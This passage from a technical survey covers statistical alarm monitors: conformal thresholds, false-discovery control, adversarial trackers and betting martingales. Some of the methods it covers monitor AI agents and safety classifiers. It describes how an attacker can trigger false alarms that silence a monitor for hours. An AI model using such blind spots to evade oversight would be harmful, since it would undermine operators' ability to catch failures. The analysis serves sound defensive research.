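in the main experiments. A perfect result, D = 0, gives γ = 1 and a division by zero. At D = 0.01, γ is about 0.95 and P has to be 20 times smaller than the threshold. An accurate simulator therefore makes the monitor nearly blind unless the operator caps γ.

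The method reduces the number of collections, but not the number of normal items needed to reach a given threshold. For P/(1 − γ) to reach α_t, a batch needs about 1/((1 − γ)α_t) items. The monitor collects a batch with probability 1 − γE[Q], which is at least 1 − γ, so it uses on average at least about 1/α_t items per step, the number it would need without a simulator. In the running example with γ = 0.5, it would need about 15 million normal items a day instead of 10 million. The method makes sense where each collection has a fixed overhead, such as waking up a sensor network, and extra items in a batch add little to it.

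The first experiment used 7,200 thyroid records in two age groups. A third of the records trained the score, a third trained the simulator, and the rest supplied real calibration data. Results were averaged over 100 random splits. C-PP-COAD kept the smoothed FDR below the 10% target with three kinds of score. Fixed thresholds often detected more anomalies but tended to exceed the target. They were also a weak baseline, because they were set at the 90th percentile of scores on the training data.

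A second comparison on the same records, also with 100 splits, separated the effects of context and simulation. C-PP-COAD had more power than a version without context or a version with neither context nor simulator. A version with context and only real data had the most power among the methods with a guarantee, but it collected real data at every step. Using only synthetic data required no such collection, but the FDR sometimes exceeded the target.

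The other data set had 10,000 simulated samples from a radio network in which several control programs can interfere with each other. Conflicts made up 10% of the samples, and the level of program activity defined four contexts. The results over 100 runs were similar, with the FDR staying below 10% and C-PP-COAD needing fewer collections than the methods that use only real data. Lowering γ increased both power and data use, as the formulas imply.

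### What 48 calibration items can support

The small batches in the thyroid experiment make its results hard to interpret. Spreading a third of the 7,200 records over 50 steps leaves about 48 real items per step. A conformal p-value from 48 items cannot be smaller than 1/49, or about 0.02, and dividing by 1 − γ raises this minimum.

The first comparison used δ = 0.95. With η = 1, the threshold starts at 0.005 and would reach only about 0.016 even if every item triggered an alarm, which is too low for any batch of 48 real items to trigger one. The synthetic p-value Q could trigger an alarm, but the monitor relies on Q only with probability γQ, so an item with Q below 0.016 would trigger an alarm this way less than 2% of the time. A smaller η would make detection even harder.

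The formulas published in 2025 avoid this limit because they mistakenly omit the "+1" in the numerator. A normal item therefore gets P = 0 and triggers an alarm about 2% of the time, four times the starting threshold. In a long stream of normal items, with η = 1, the smoothed FDR would be above 20%, more than twice the target.

The measured rates below 10% are consistent with this, because the test streams contained anomalies and true alarms lower the ratio. But the reported power must come either from the missing "+1" or from an unstated setting such as a large η. With the correct formula, each batch would need at least 399 items at a threshold of 0.005 and γ = 0.5.

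### Anomalies in the calibration set

Operators often calibrate on recent traffic that has not been checked for anomalies. In the running example, 0.1% of items are anomalous, so 999 unchecked items contain about one anomaly on average. *Robust conformal outlier detection under contaminated reference data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that, under realistic conditions, such contamination lowers the false-alarm rate. Anomalies usually have high scores, so they raise the cutoff, which also makes the monitor detect fewer anomalies.

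The loss of power can be large. Suppose every anomaly scores higher than every normal item, which would normally give 100% power, and the calibration set contains m anomalies like those in the stream. If m is at least ℓ, the cutoff is an anomaly's score, and a new anomaly exceeds it with probability ℓ/(m + 1). The table shows this power for a threshold of 0.001.

| Anomalies in the calibration set | 999 items | 9,999 items | 99,999 items |
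|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

A single anomaly among 999 calibration items halves the power. A larger calibration set helps if the share of anomalies is no higher than the threshold, but barely helps if the share is well above it.

Contamination can also raise the false-alarm rate if the anomalies have low scores and so only enlarge the set, but the increase is limited. Let n₀ be the number of normal items in the set. An item that scores above the ℓ-th highest of all calibration scores also scores above the ℓ-th highest normal one, so a normal item triggers an alarm with probability at most ℓ/(n₀ + 1). With 50 anomalies among 999 items and a target of 1%, the bound is 10/950, or about 1.05%, whatever the anomalies' scores.

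Cleaning the set carelessly is more dangerous. An operator might delete the highest-scoring 1% of 9,999 calibration items, assuming they are anomalies, when all the items are normal. With the 9,899 that remain, a threshold of 0.001 puts the cutoff at the ninth-highest score. That score ranked 109th in the original set, so the false-positive rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the target.

The same error can build up automatically. Suppose a monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 1% regularly replaces its calibration set with recent items that raised no alarm. Each replacement leaves out the normal items that triggered false alarms, which lowers the next cutoff. With large calibration sets, the false-alarm rate rises to about 2% after one replacement and 10.5% after ten, even if normal traffic never changes.

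Bashari, Sesia and Romano propose using a limited labelling budget to check the most suspicious calibration items and removing only those that a person confirms as anomalies, so high-scoring normal items stay in the set. The reviewer's mistakes can still change the false-positive rate, especially when ℓ is small. If ℓ = 1, wrongly removing the highest-scoring normal item doubles the rate.

For a fixed threshold, a person needs to review only the highest-scoring calibration items. They work down from the top score until they have confirmed ℓ normal items, and the score of the last one becomes the cutoff. With 9,999 items, a threshold of 0.001 and ten high-scoring anomalies, this takes about 20 checks. Any anomalies further down only increase the size of the calibration set, and the bound above limits their effect.

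## Guarantees that hold for every input sequence

The false-discovery bounds in the previous sections all assume something about how normal items score. A faulty sensor or an attacker who chooses the inputs can break such an assumption. Some guarantees, called adversarial or pathwise, hold for every possible sequence of items and scores, including one that an attacker designs after studying the monitor. They are weaker than the earlier bounds, and the useful ones need feedback.

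### Why scores alone are not enough

A monitor that receives only scores can keep the FDP below 10% on every sequence only if it never raises an alarm. If it raises an alarm on some sequence, the same scores could have come from normal items only. The monitor would then raise the same alarms, but all of them would be false, so the FDP would be 100%.

Randomising the monitor's decisions barely helps. When all items are normal, the FDR equals the probability of at least one alarm, so a monitor that bounds the FDR at 10% on every sequence can have at most a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm, even during an attack. This limit does not apply to conformal methods, because they assume that normal items rarely produce extreme scores.

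Even immediate labels do not make it possible to guarantee an ordinary FDP below 100% on every input sequence either. The first alarm may be false, which puts the FDP at 100% before the monitor can react. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) extends this to long streams. If an opponent makes every alarm false, no bound that approaches a target below 100% over time can hold unless the monitor raises no alarms on that stream.

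A bound on false alarms per item is easier to achieve. A monitor that raises at most one alarm per 1,000 items satisfies such a bound without any labels, since false alarms cannot outnumber alarms. But it would raise at most one alarm during a fault that lasts 1,000 items. With feedback, a monitor can limit false alarms without limiting true ones.

### A threshold that rises after each false alarm

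In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to adjust forecasts when the data may change arbitrarily. The method outputs a set of plausible values, making later sets larger whenever the true value falls outside the set and slightly smaller otherwise. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) analyses a version called the quantile tracker, which adjusts a threshold on the score directly.

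A monitor can use the same update if a false alarm takes the place of a missed value. Assume that all scores lie between 0 and B, and let F_t be 1 if item t raises a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the current threshold q_t, and then sets

q_{t+1} = max(0, q_t + g(F_t − α)).

α is the target number of false alarms per item, and g is the step size. A false alarm raises the threshold by g(1 − α). Any other outcome lowers it by gα, until it reaches zero. If α is 0.001, one false alarm raises the threshold as much as 999 items without one lower it.

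After T items, with a starting threshold between 0 and B, the number of false alarms per item is at most

α + (B + g)/(gT).

The proof has three steps and involves no probability.

1. The threshold never exceeds B + g. It only rises after an alarm, and an alarm requires a score above q_t, so q_t was below B just before the rise.
2. Cutting off the threshold at zero can only make it larger, so q_{t+1} − q_t is at least g(F_t − α). Dividing by g gives F_t − α ≤ (q_{t+1} − q_t)/g.
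3. Add up this inequality over all T items. On the right, every intermediate threshold appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. The number of false alarms is therefore at most αT + (q_{T+1} − q_1)/g, which is at most αT + (B + g)/g.

With B = 1 and g = 0.05, the last term is 21. In the running example of 10,000 items a day, a target of 0.001 allows at most 10 + 21 = 31 false alarms on the first day and 300 + 21 = 321 in the first 30 days. The scores can come from any model, and the proof does not require the items to be independent or the model to be good.

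If the threshold starts at B, the number of false alarms since the start exceeds αT by less than one. But the monitor can then detect almost nothing at first, because the threshold falls by only 0.00005 per item.

A monitor needs labels only for the items that raise an alarm. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that the original algorithm needs to know only whether the prediction set contained the true value. A monitor needs even less information. An item that raised no alarm cannot be a false alarm, so F_t is zero whether or not anyone checks the item.

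The cutoff at zero limits the burst of false alarms that can follow a quiet period. Without it, ten days with no false alarms would lower the threshold by 5, to about −4, and the monitor could then raise about 100 false alarms in a row before the threshold rose above 1 again, which is another case of piggybacking. With the cutoff, the proof works for any stretch of the stream, so no stretch of T items contains more than αT + 21 false alarms.

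### The bound over recent items

An operator may want to know the false-alarm rate over recent items instead of since launch. As with the decaying-memory FDR, each item can count with weight δ to the power of its age. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the weighted count V_δ(T) into an average per item. This average satisfies

(1 − δ) V_δ(T) ≤ α + (1 − δ)(B + g)/g.

The proof multiplies the inequality in step 2 by δ^{T−t} before adding, so the intermediate thresholds no longer cancel completely. Each q_t from the second to the T-th has coefficient −(1 − δ)δ^{T−t}, and the first has coefficient −δ^{T−1}. Since no threshold is negative, these terms cannot raise the total, which is therefore at most q_{T+1}, and q_{T+1} is at most B + g.

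The table shows the excess for B = 1 and g = 0.05.

| δ | Memory (items) | Excess over α | Bound for α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.21 | 21.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.021 | 2.2% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.0021 | 0.3% |

Over a memory of 100 items, the guaranteed upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 200 times the target. A better proof could not lower this bound much, because if the threshold is at zero and successive normal items all have the highest possible score, the monitor raises exactly 21 false alarms in a row before the threshold passes 1. The bound is therefore loose over the past quarter of an hour but much tighter over the past day.

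### Choosing the score scale and the step size

A larger step reduces the excess but makes the threshold jump further after each false alarm. The harm depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the score is 1 − p, where p is a conformal p-value. A target of 0.001 then corresponds to a threshold of 0.999, and a single false alarm with g = 0.05 lifts it to 1.049, above any possible score. If normal items have independent, uniform p-values, this tracker cannot raise any alarm about 80% of the time. Reducing g to 0.001 brings this below 10%, but the bound on the excess grows to 1,001 false alarms, or 100 days' worth at the intended rate.

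A logarithmic scale works much better. With 9,999 calibration items, p is never below 0.0001, so log₁₀(1/p)/4 always lies between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.001 becomes a score of 0.75. With g = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80, which lowers the cutoff on p from 0.001 to about 0.0006. The monitor stays usable, and the excess is still 21 false alarms. The bound holds even if the p-values are invalid, because the proof requires only that the scores stay between 0 and 1.

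With a constant step, the threshold never settles. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent data from one source and a fixed score, the threshold returns infinitely often to levels where the prediction sets always contain the true value and to levels where they never do. For a monitor, this corresponds to flagging no normal items at some times and all of them at others. Flagging all of them may be extremely rare, because on the logarithmic scale the threshold would take 15,000 consecutive items without a false alarm to fall from 0.75 to 0.

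Their remedy is to shrink the step over time. If g_t is the step at item t and never increases, the excess per item is at most (B + g₁)/(g_T T), and the proof is the same as for the discounted bound. Steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t also make the threshold converge to the correct value when the data are independent and come from one source.

For small targets, though, the guarantee is very weak. With g_t = 0.05/t^0.6, the bound allows an excess of about 182,000 false alarms after a year of the running example, against an intended total of 3,650. A small step also slows the response if the data change later. The paper's method lets the operator increase the step again after an apparent change, but each increase loosens the bound.

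Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Even with a perfectly chosen fixed threshold, the number of false alarms fluctuates randomly. In the running example, it would average 3,650 a year with a standard deviation of about 60. A method that must stay much closer to its target than that has to keep departing from the ideal threshold. They prove that requiring the error per item to shrink at a rate of 1/√T or slower does not worsen the rate at which a method learns from independent data, but requiring it to shrink any faster does.

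This result concerns limits both above and below the target. When they differ, the looser one determines the penalty. A monitor usually needs only an upper limit on false alarms, so it need not incur this penalty.

Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when necessary to stay within the limit. A monitor could similarly use a fixed conformal threshold and withhold an alarm only if one more false alarm would break the limit. The override should rarely be needed if the calibration set is representative and the slack in the limit is several times the normal fluctuation.

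### What the tracker's bound leaves open

Like a fixed threshold, the tracker does not bound the share of alarms that are false. It does not quite bound the FPR either, because it divides by all items instead of only the normal ones. If half the items are anomalous, the share of normal items flagged can be twice the target.

As with the earlier bounds, a monitor can satisfy this one without detecting anything, for example by flagging every thousandth item regardless of its score. Flagging each item at random with probability 0.001 also meets the target on average. Anyone offering a monitor with an every-sequence guarantee should therefore report its detection rate separately.

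An attacker can also exploit the update. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 on the logarithmic scale. Six harmless items in a row with the highest possible score would raise it to about 1.05. Analysts would correctly label all six alarms as false, and the monitor could not raise another alarm for roughly the next 1,000 items, or about 2.4 hours. The guarantee holds throughout the attack because it limits only false alarms. An operator who expects attacks could cap the threshold, but would lose the guarantee whenever the cap applies.

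### Late, missing and wrong labels

The update needs each label before the next item arrives, which in the running example means within nine seconds. To remove this requirement, the monitor can treat every alarm as false at first and raise the threshold immediately. If someone later confirms that the alarm was real, the monitor lowers the threshold by g, though not below zero. The bound since launch still holds, because the number of unconfirmed alarms is never less than the number of false ones, but the threshold is higher than it needs to be until the labels arrive. If no labels ever arrive, the monitor limits its total number of alarms.

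Other methods for prediction sets receive feedback on only some rounds. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lists several whose bounds hold for adversarial sequences if every round has a positive chance of feedback.

Wrong labels weaken the guarantee. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, tested the original tracker on an image-recognition task with a 10% target for missed labels. As they reversed more of the feedback at random, the prediction sets grew too large. At that target, around 90% of rounds should be successes, so random reversals mostly turn successes into apparent failures, which push the threshold up.

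When an analyst labels a false alarm as real, the threshold does not rise, so each such mistake adds one to the permitted number of false alarms. Labeling a real alarm as false raises the threshold unnecessarily and makes the monitor less likely to detect real anomalies. If analysts mislabel 10% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, and nearly all alarms are false, the number of false alarms can exceed the limit by about 11%.

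Wang and colleagues propose a filter that ignores impossible reports. For example, when the threshold is above every possible score, the prediction set contains every label, so a reported miss must be wrong. The monitor's update does not need the filter in this case, because the monitor cannot raise an alarm at such a threshold and there is therefore no alarm to mislabel.

### Bounding the false share of alarms on every sequence

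With immediate labels, a monitor can bound a smoothed version of the FDP on every sequence by refusing to raise any alarm it could not afford to get wrong. Let V and R be the discounted numbers of false alarms and of all alarms just before the new item, after applying the latest discount. The monitor raises an alarm only if the score is high enough and

(V + 1)/(R + 1 + η) ≤ α.

The left side is what the smoothed, discounted FDP would become if the alarm were false. If the alarm is true, the ratio is lower. If there is no alarm, V shrinks by the factor δ while R + η shrinks proportionally less, so the ratio cannot rise. The ratio therefore never exceeds α on any sequence.

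This bound holds at every moment, whereas the earlier sFDR bound was an average. It requires frequent silence in return. Take α = 0.1, η = 10 and δ = 0.99. The first alarm passes the test because 1/11 is below 0.1. If it is false, V and R both equal 0.99^k after k more items, and the monitor can raise another alarm only when

(0.99^k + 1)/(0.99^k + 11) ≤ 0.1.

This requires 0.99^k to be at most 1/9, which first happens at k = 219. One false alarm therefore silences the monitor for 219 steps, or about half an hour in the running example, however extreme the scores are. An attacker who can cause one false alarm can then act for that long without triggering another.

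Recent true alarms can keep a false alarm from stopping the monitor from flagging the next item. For example, after nine true alarms in a row, the monitor can raise a false one and still flag the item that follows.

Earlier false alarms still count a little, so later waits last about 230 items. Even this strict rule could therefore raise about 43 false alarms a day in a stream of only normal items. The smoothing constant η keeps the smoothed ratio within its target despite these false alarms. The rule can raise a first alarm only if η is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 for a 10% target. But the ratio without smoothing can be up to 1 + η times as large as the smoothed one, so its bound is at least 100%. The impossibility argument rules out a better bound. The bound becomes informative only when alarms are frequent. With a discounted total of 50 alarms, at most 12% of that total can be false.

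OnlineSCI, the method of Humbert and colleagues, bounds the ordinary FDP but allows an excess that shrinks as alarms accumulate. It changes the threshold only after an alarm, raising it if the alarm was false and lowering it slightly if it was true. After N alarms with a constant step g, the FDP is at most

α + (B + g)/(gN).

With B = 1 and g = 0.05, the bound is α + 21/N. For a target of 10%, it falls to 20% after 210 alarms, or about two weeks at 16 alarms a day. The paper recommends steps that shrink like 1/N^0.75. If the first step is 1, the bound takes 160,000 alarms to fall to 20%, or about 27 years at the same rate.

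If too many alarms are false, the threshold eventually passes the highest possible score. OnlineSCI then raises no more alarms, and it cannot recover because only alarms change the threshold. Humbert and colleagues call this freezing and prove that any method with such a bound must stop raising alarms on some sequence. In their main simulation, the threshold starts at 0.5, the highest score is 1 and the first false alarm adds 0.9, so the method would freeze if its first alarm were false. They suggest restarting with new settings, but the allowed excess then also starts over.

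The simulated streams are more favourable than a typical monitoring stream. When 20% of items were anomalies, the method's FDP approached the 10% target, while LORD++ raised no alarms in the example shown. With a fixed score, the method needs labels only for alarms. The best-performing version also retrained its score during the stream and needed a label for every item.

### Methods that need stronger assumptions

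Other methods also adjust a threshold during deployment, and some have similar-sounding guarantees. Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2024) claim guarantees "without any distributional assumptions" for the method in *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences*, which uses no labels. Two related methods use human labels for a sample of items. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) adjusts only the threshold, while *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the score. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adds feedback to LORD++.

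| Method | What it bounds | Labels | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile tracker | False alarms per item | Alarms | Bounded scores |
| Humbert and colleagues | FDP, with an excess that shrinks with the number of alarms | Alarms, if the score is fixed | Bounded scores |
| Sun and colleagues | Wrong decisions, with abstention allowed | None | Independent scores, rare changes, a known share of anomalies |
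| Vishwakarma and colleagues; Yamada and colleagues | Share of anomalies missed | Alarms and a random sample of other items | Independent items from a fixed mixture |
| Lu and colleagues | FDR or mFDR | Any available | Independent p-values for the FDR, conditionally valid ones for the mFDR |

Sun and colleagues avoid the impossibility argument by defining an anomaly as any score above a known quantile of the current score distribution. With the quantile set at 99.9%, one item in 1,000 is an anomaly by definition, even if nothing is wrong. If a fault lasts long enough for the method to adapt, only the highest 0.1% of scores during the fault count as anomalies. This definition suits a team that wants a fixed number of items to investigate, but the team can't use it to determine whether those items are really abnormal.

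The method calculates a confidence sequence, a range that, with high probability, contains the true quantile at all times. It flags scores above the range, passes scores below it and abstains on those inside. When ranges calculated from different parts of the stream no longer overlap, it concludes that the distribution has changed and restarts. The phrase "without any distributional assumptions" means that the scores can have any continuous distribution. The proof still requires the scores to be independent, their distribution to stay constant between changes, and the changes to be far enough apart to detect.

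In the two methods with sampled labels, "false positive" has the opposite meaning from the one used here. It means that the detector accepted an anomalous item as normal, so their FPR bound limits missed anomalies. A bound on false alarms alone does not limit these misses. Yamada and colleagues report that existing detectors, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, missed between 32% and 91% of anomalous ones on one benchmark.

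In both methods, a person labels every flagged item and a random sample of the rest. The methods weight each anomaly found in the sample by 1/r, where r is the sampling probability, to account for anomalies nobody checked. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose estimated miss rate, plus a margin for statistical error, is within the target.

This method is slow when anomalies are rare, because a person has to label every item until there are enough confirmed anomalies for the margin to fall below the target. With a target of 5%, 95% confidence and 1,000 candidate thresholds, Vishwakarma and colleagues' formula requires roughly 18,000 anomalies. Collecting them at 10 a day would take about five years. Their synthetic test used a stream in which 20% of items were anomalous.

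Retraining the score brings back the problem of calibrating on training data. Yamada and colleagues prove their result for a variant that estimates the miss rate only from items collected after the latest retraining. They expect temporary violations while the method adapts to any change in the anomalies.

Even without such a guarantee, labeling a small random sample of unflagged items can reveal missed anomalies, which labeling only the alarms cannot do. In the running example with 60% power, the monitor misses four anomalies a day. Checking 1% of the unflagged items would require about 100 labels a day and find one of these anomalies about every 25 days.

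Lu and colleagues keep the running estimate behind LORD++ but remove the thresholds of items that someone has confirmed as anomalies, since those cannot have been false alarms. The monitor can then spend that part of its budget again:

α_t = LORD++ threshold + sum of γ_{t−j} α_j over confirmed anomalies j.

The rule works with delayed labels and when only alarms are labeled. It bounds the FDR if each normal item's p-value is independent of all the others. Its mFDR bound requires p-values that remain valid given earlier decisions and labels. The guarantee therefore fails on a sequence in which normal items start to produce extreme p-values, even if analysts promptly label every alarm as false. A confirmed false alarm does not raise the estimate, which already includes that item's threshold, and the rule still grants the reward for that alarm. The tracker, by contrast, becomes stricter after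 every confirmed false alarm.

Lu and colleagues report substantial gains in power, but labelling only the alarms adds little to the budget when anomalies are rare. Confirming an anomaly that the monitor tested at a threshold of 0.001 returns 0.001 to the budget, whereas the alarm itself has already added 0.1. The gain is larger during a long fault, when thresholds are high. After the fault of 1,000 items in the earlier example, confirmed labels would raise the LORD++ threshold from about 0.028 to about 0.038, at a point when LORD++ was already producing too many false alarms.

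## Alarms about a whole run or a lasting change

The methods so far test one item at a time. Someone supervising an AI agent may want one verdict per task, even though a task can take a hundred steps. Someone watching a sensor may want to know whether its readings have changed permanently. Both need a monitor that combines evidence over many steps.

Testing every step at level α does not keep the false-alarm rate over a whole run at α, because false alarms accumulate. In the earlier example, a 5% rate per step gave about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. Gao calculates that this chance rises to 64.2% over twenty. If the steps are dependent, the chance over twenty steps can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

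An operator can correct for this with alpha-spending. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 100-step run at 1%, the monitor would test each step at 0.0001. This works under any dependence between steps, but it requires at least 9,999 calibration items and misses evidence that builds up gradually. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would not raise an alarm, although three independent normal steps produce p-values that small only one time in a million.

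### Choosing the alarm unit

The alarm unit is whatever the operator counts as one opportunity for a false alarm, such as a step, an attempt or a task. In Gao's test of monitors for hidden instructions, the unit was a set of ten attempts at the same case, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. This unit suits a system that may retry a task, but not one that runs each task once. The results changed sharply when Gao counted fewer attempts.

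After fixing the unit, the operator can score each normal unit by its highest step score and set a threshold on those maxima, just as for single items. The steps within a unit can depend on each other in any way, because the maximum reflects that dependence. But each unit counts as only one calibration item, however many steps it contains.

To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent normal units, by the same binomial calculation as for single items. A 10% limit requires at least 29. In Gao's test on browser agents, the calibration data had only 23 normal units, so the monitor could not set either threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because reporting a false-positive rate of zero would have made the monitor look successful.

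Having enough calibration units does not help if they come from a different source than the test cases. Gao's hidden-instruction test had 100 normal calibration cases, and the upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at the 10% threshold was 8.9%. But one monitor's actual rate in that test was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a rate that high would have occurred with a probability of about 0.2%.

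The threshold can also vary during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies it for robots because the failure score changes as the task proceeds, even in successful runs. It calibrates the whole curve of thresholds on successful runs, so the false-alarm bound applies to the run as a whole rather than to each moment separately.

### CURA: one threshold for a whole run

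*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A normal item is a whole run in which the agent completes its task, so any alarm on such a run is false.

At each step, CURA combines six signals into a risk score S_t. They include the amount of text the agent has written and whether it keeps seeing the same screens. CURA then updates a running total,

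W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Several mildly suspicious steps can trigger an alarm together, while ordinary steps pull the total back towards zero.

Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold by starting with a very strict one and lowering it step by step. At each step they count the successful calibration runs that trigger an alarm, and they stop when an exact binomial test can no longer rule out an alarm rate above the target. With 100 calibration runs, for example, a threshold passes if at most 1 run triggers an alarm for a 5% target, 4 for a 10% target, or 13 for a 20% target. With 95% probability over the calibration runs, the chance of an alarm on a new successful run is then at most the target.

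The data came from 361 computer tasks, of which the agent completed 290 and failed 71. Kumar and colleagues randomly divided the successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. The table's last column applies the average rates to all the successes and failures.

| Target FPR | Mean FPR on test runs | Splits above the target | Failures detected | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
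| 5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 24% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 41% | 36% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 56% | 51% |

The mean false-alarm rates are well below the targets because the binomial test leaves a margin for unlucky calibration sets. The share of alarms that are false looks tolerable mainly because this agent failed on one task in five. If it failed on one in fifty, about 87% of the alarms at the 10% target would be false.

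CURA succeeds partly because failed runs are longer. A trigger that simply fires after 40 steps also met the 10% target and detected 34% of failures. The bound depends heavily on the agent staying the same. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled, and Kumar and colleagues say the threshold needs recalibrating for each such setup.

### Betting against normality

CURA needs whole normal runs to calibrate its threshold. If each step already has a valid p-value, a monitor can combine the p-values directly by treating them as bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by

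0.5 / √p

at every step. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and one of 1 halves it. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. Three p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which is enough for α = 0.01.

The bet is fair because 0.5/√p averages exactly 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. If p-values from normal data tend to be larger than uniform ones, the average is lower. The monitor's expected wealth therefore does not grow as long as everything is normal.

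Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns this into a bound on false alarms:

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is still at most 1. If the monitor reaches 1/α with probability q, those cases contribute at least q/α to the average. Therefore q/α ≤ 1, so q ≤ α. The bound covers the whole run, even if the run never ends, and the operator can check the wealth after every step without correcting for repeated checks.

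Wealth is a test martingale if it starts at 1, never becomes negative and always has an expected next value equal to its current value. It is a test supermartingale if the expected next value can also be lower. Both are e-processes, meaning that their expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. The individual factors are e-values, like those in e-LOND.

A monitor can bet on something other than p-values. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model which predicts that an agent's move will succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because the average multiplier under the model is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If moves actually succeed 95% of the time, the wealth grows by about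 4.6% per move and typically reaches 100 after about 103 moves. A poorly chosen bet delays detection but does not raise the false-alarm rate, provided the bet is fair.

### Why each p-value must be valid given the earlier ones

The bets are fair only if the p-values are conditionally valid. LORD++ needs this only at its current threshold, but betting needs it at every level:

P(p_t ≤ u | all earlier p-values) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

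Suppose a sensor gets stuck and the monitor receives the same p-value at every step. If that value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each p-value is valid on its own, but the wealth grows at every step if the value is below 0.25. The monitor therefore has a 25% chance of eventually raising a false alarm, however small α is.

Reusing one fixed calibration set causes a milder form of this problem, since each false alarm makes the next one more likely. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, give the probability of every possible rank, not just of those that trigger an alarm. The n calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. If N_j of the first t − 1 normal items landed in gap j, the next one lands there with probability

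(1 + N_j) / (n + t).

With 99 calibration items, the chance that five normal items in a row all outscore the whole set is about 1 in 92 million. It would be 1 in 10 billion if the p-values were independent.

Wealth can also grow when nothing is wrong. Suppose half of all calibration sets gave an average factor of 1.01 and the other half gave 0.99. The average factor across all sets would be 1, but after 1,000 normal items the average wealth would be about 10,000, so Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

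The fixed bet 0.5/√p usually loses wealth on normal items, which gives it some protection when the calibration set is large. A bet that learns from earlier p-values lacks this protection because it can learn the peculiarities of the calibration set. With 999 calibration items, the average p-value of normal items typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.009. A bet tuned in advance to the direction and size of this error could reach a wealth of 100 in about 9,000 normal items, or less than a day in the running example. A bet that has to learn the error takes longer, but a false alarm is still almost certain eventually.

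Leong used a fixed set of 500 harmless scores to monitor safety classifiers. Leong acknowledges that the required condition is unproven for such a set, so the stated false-alarm levels are nominal. The false-alarm test could not have exposed the problem because it drew its normal streams from the same 500 scores.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting version of CURA, which had a false-positive rate of 9.7% at a target of 10%. They justify its bound with Ville's inequality. The measured rate is encouraging, but the proof probably does not apply, because one of CURA's signals is an average over the last ten steps, which makes neighbouring scores similar.

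### Three ways to keep the bets fair

Vovk's online p-values avoid the problem with a growing calibration set, which contains all the items so far:

p_t = (number of earlier items that score higher + U × number of items that tie) / t.

Here U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the new item counts as tied with itself. These p-values are independent when the items are exchangeable, so the bets are exactly fair. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews the test martingales that follow from them. Because the p-values of a normal stream always have the same distribution, an operator can also simulate the monitor with random numbers (*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, 2026). For a run of limited length, simulation may justify a threshold below 1/α.

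The disadvantage is that the evidence fades. Suppose 1,000 normal items come first, and every later item is abnormal and scores higher than all of them. The hundredth abnormal item gets a p-value between 0 and 0.09, but the thousandth gets one between 0 and 0.5, because by then half the comparison group is abnormal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that test martingales of this kind also miss a change that is present from the first item. An operator can prevent such misses by starting the comparison group with known normal items.

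Kuang and Xia instead keep the calibration set fixed and calculate fair odds from their formula. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, averaged over calibration sets. They tested the method on a stream of corrupted images, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. With 30 normal calibration images, it detected the corruption within 23 images in 80% of trials, compared with within 61 images for online p-values.

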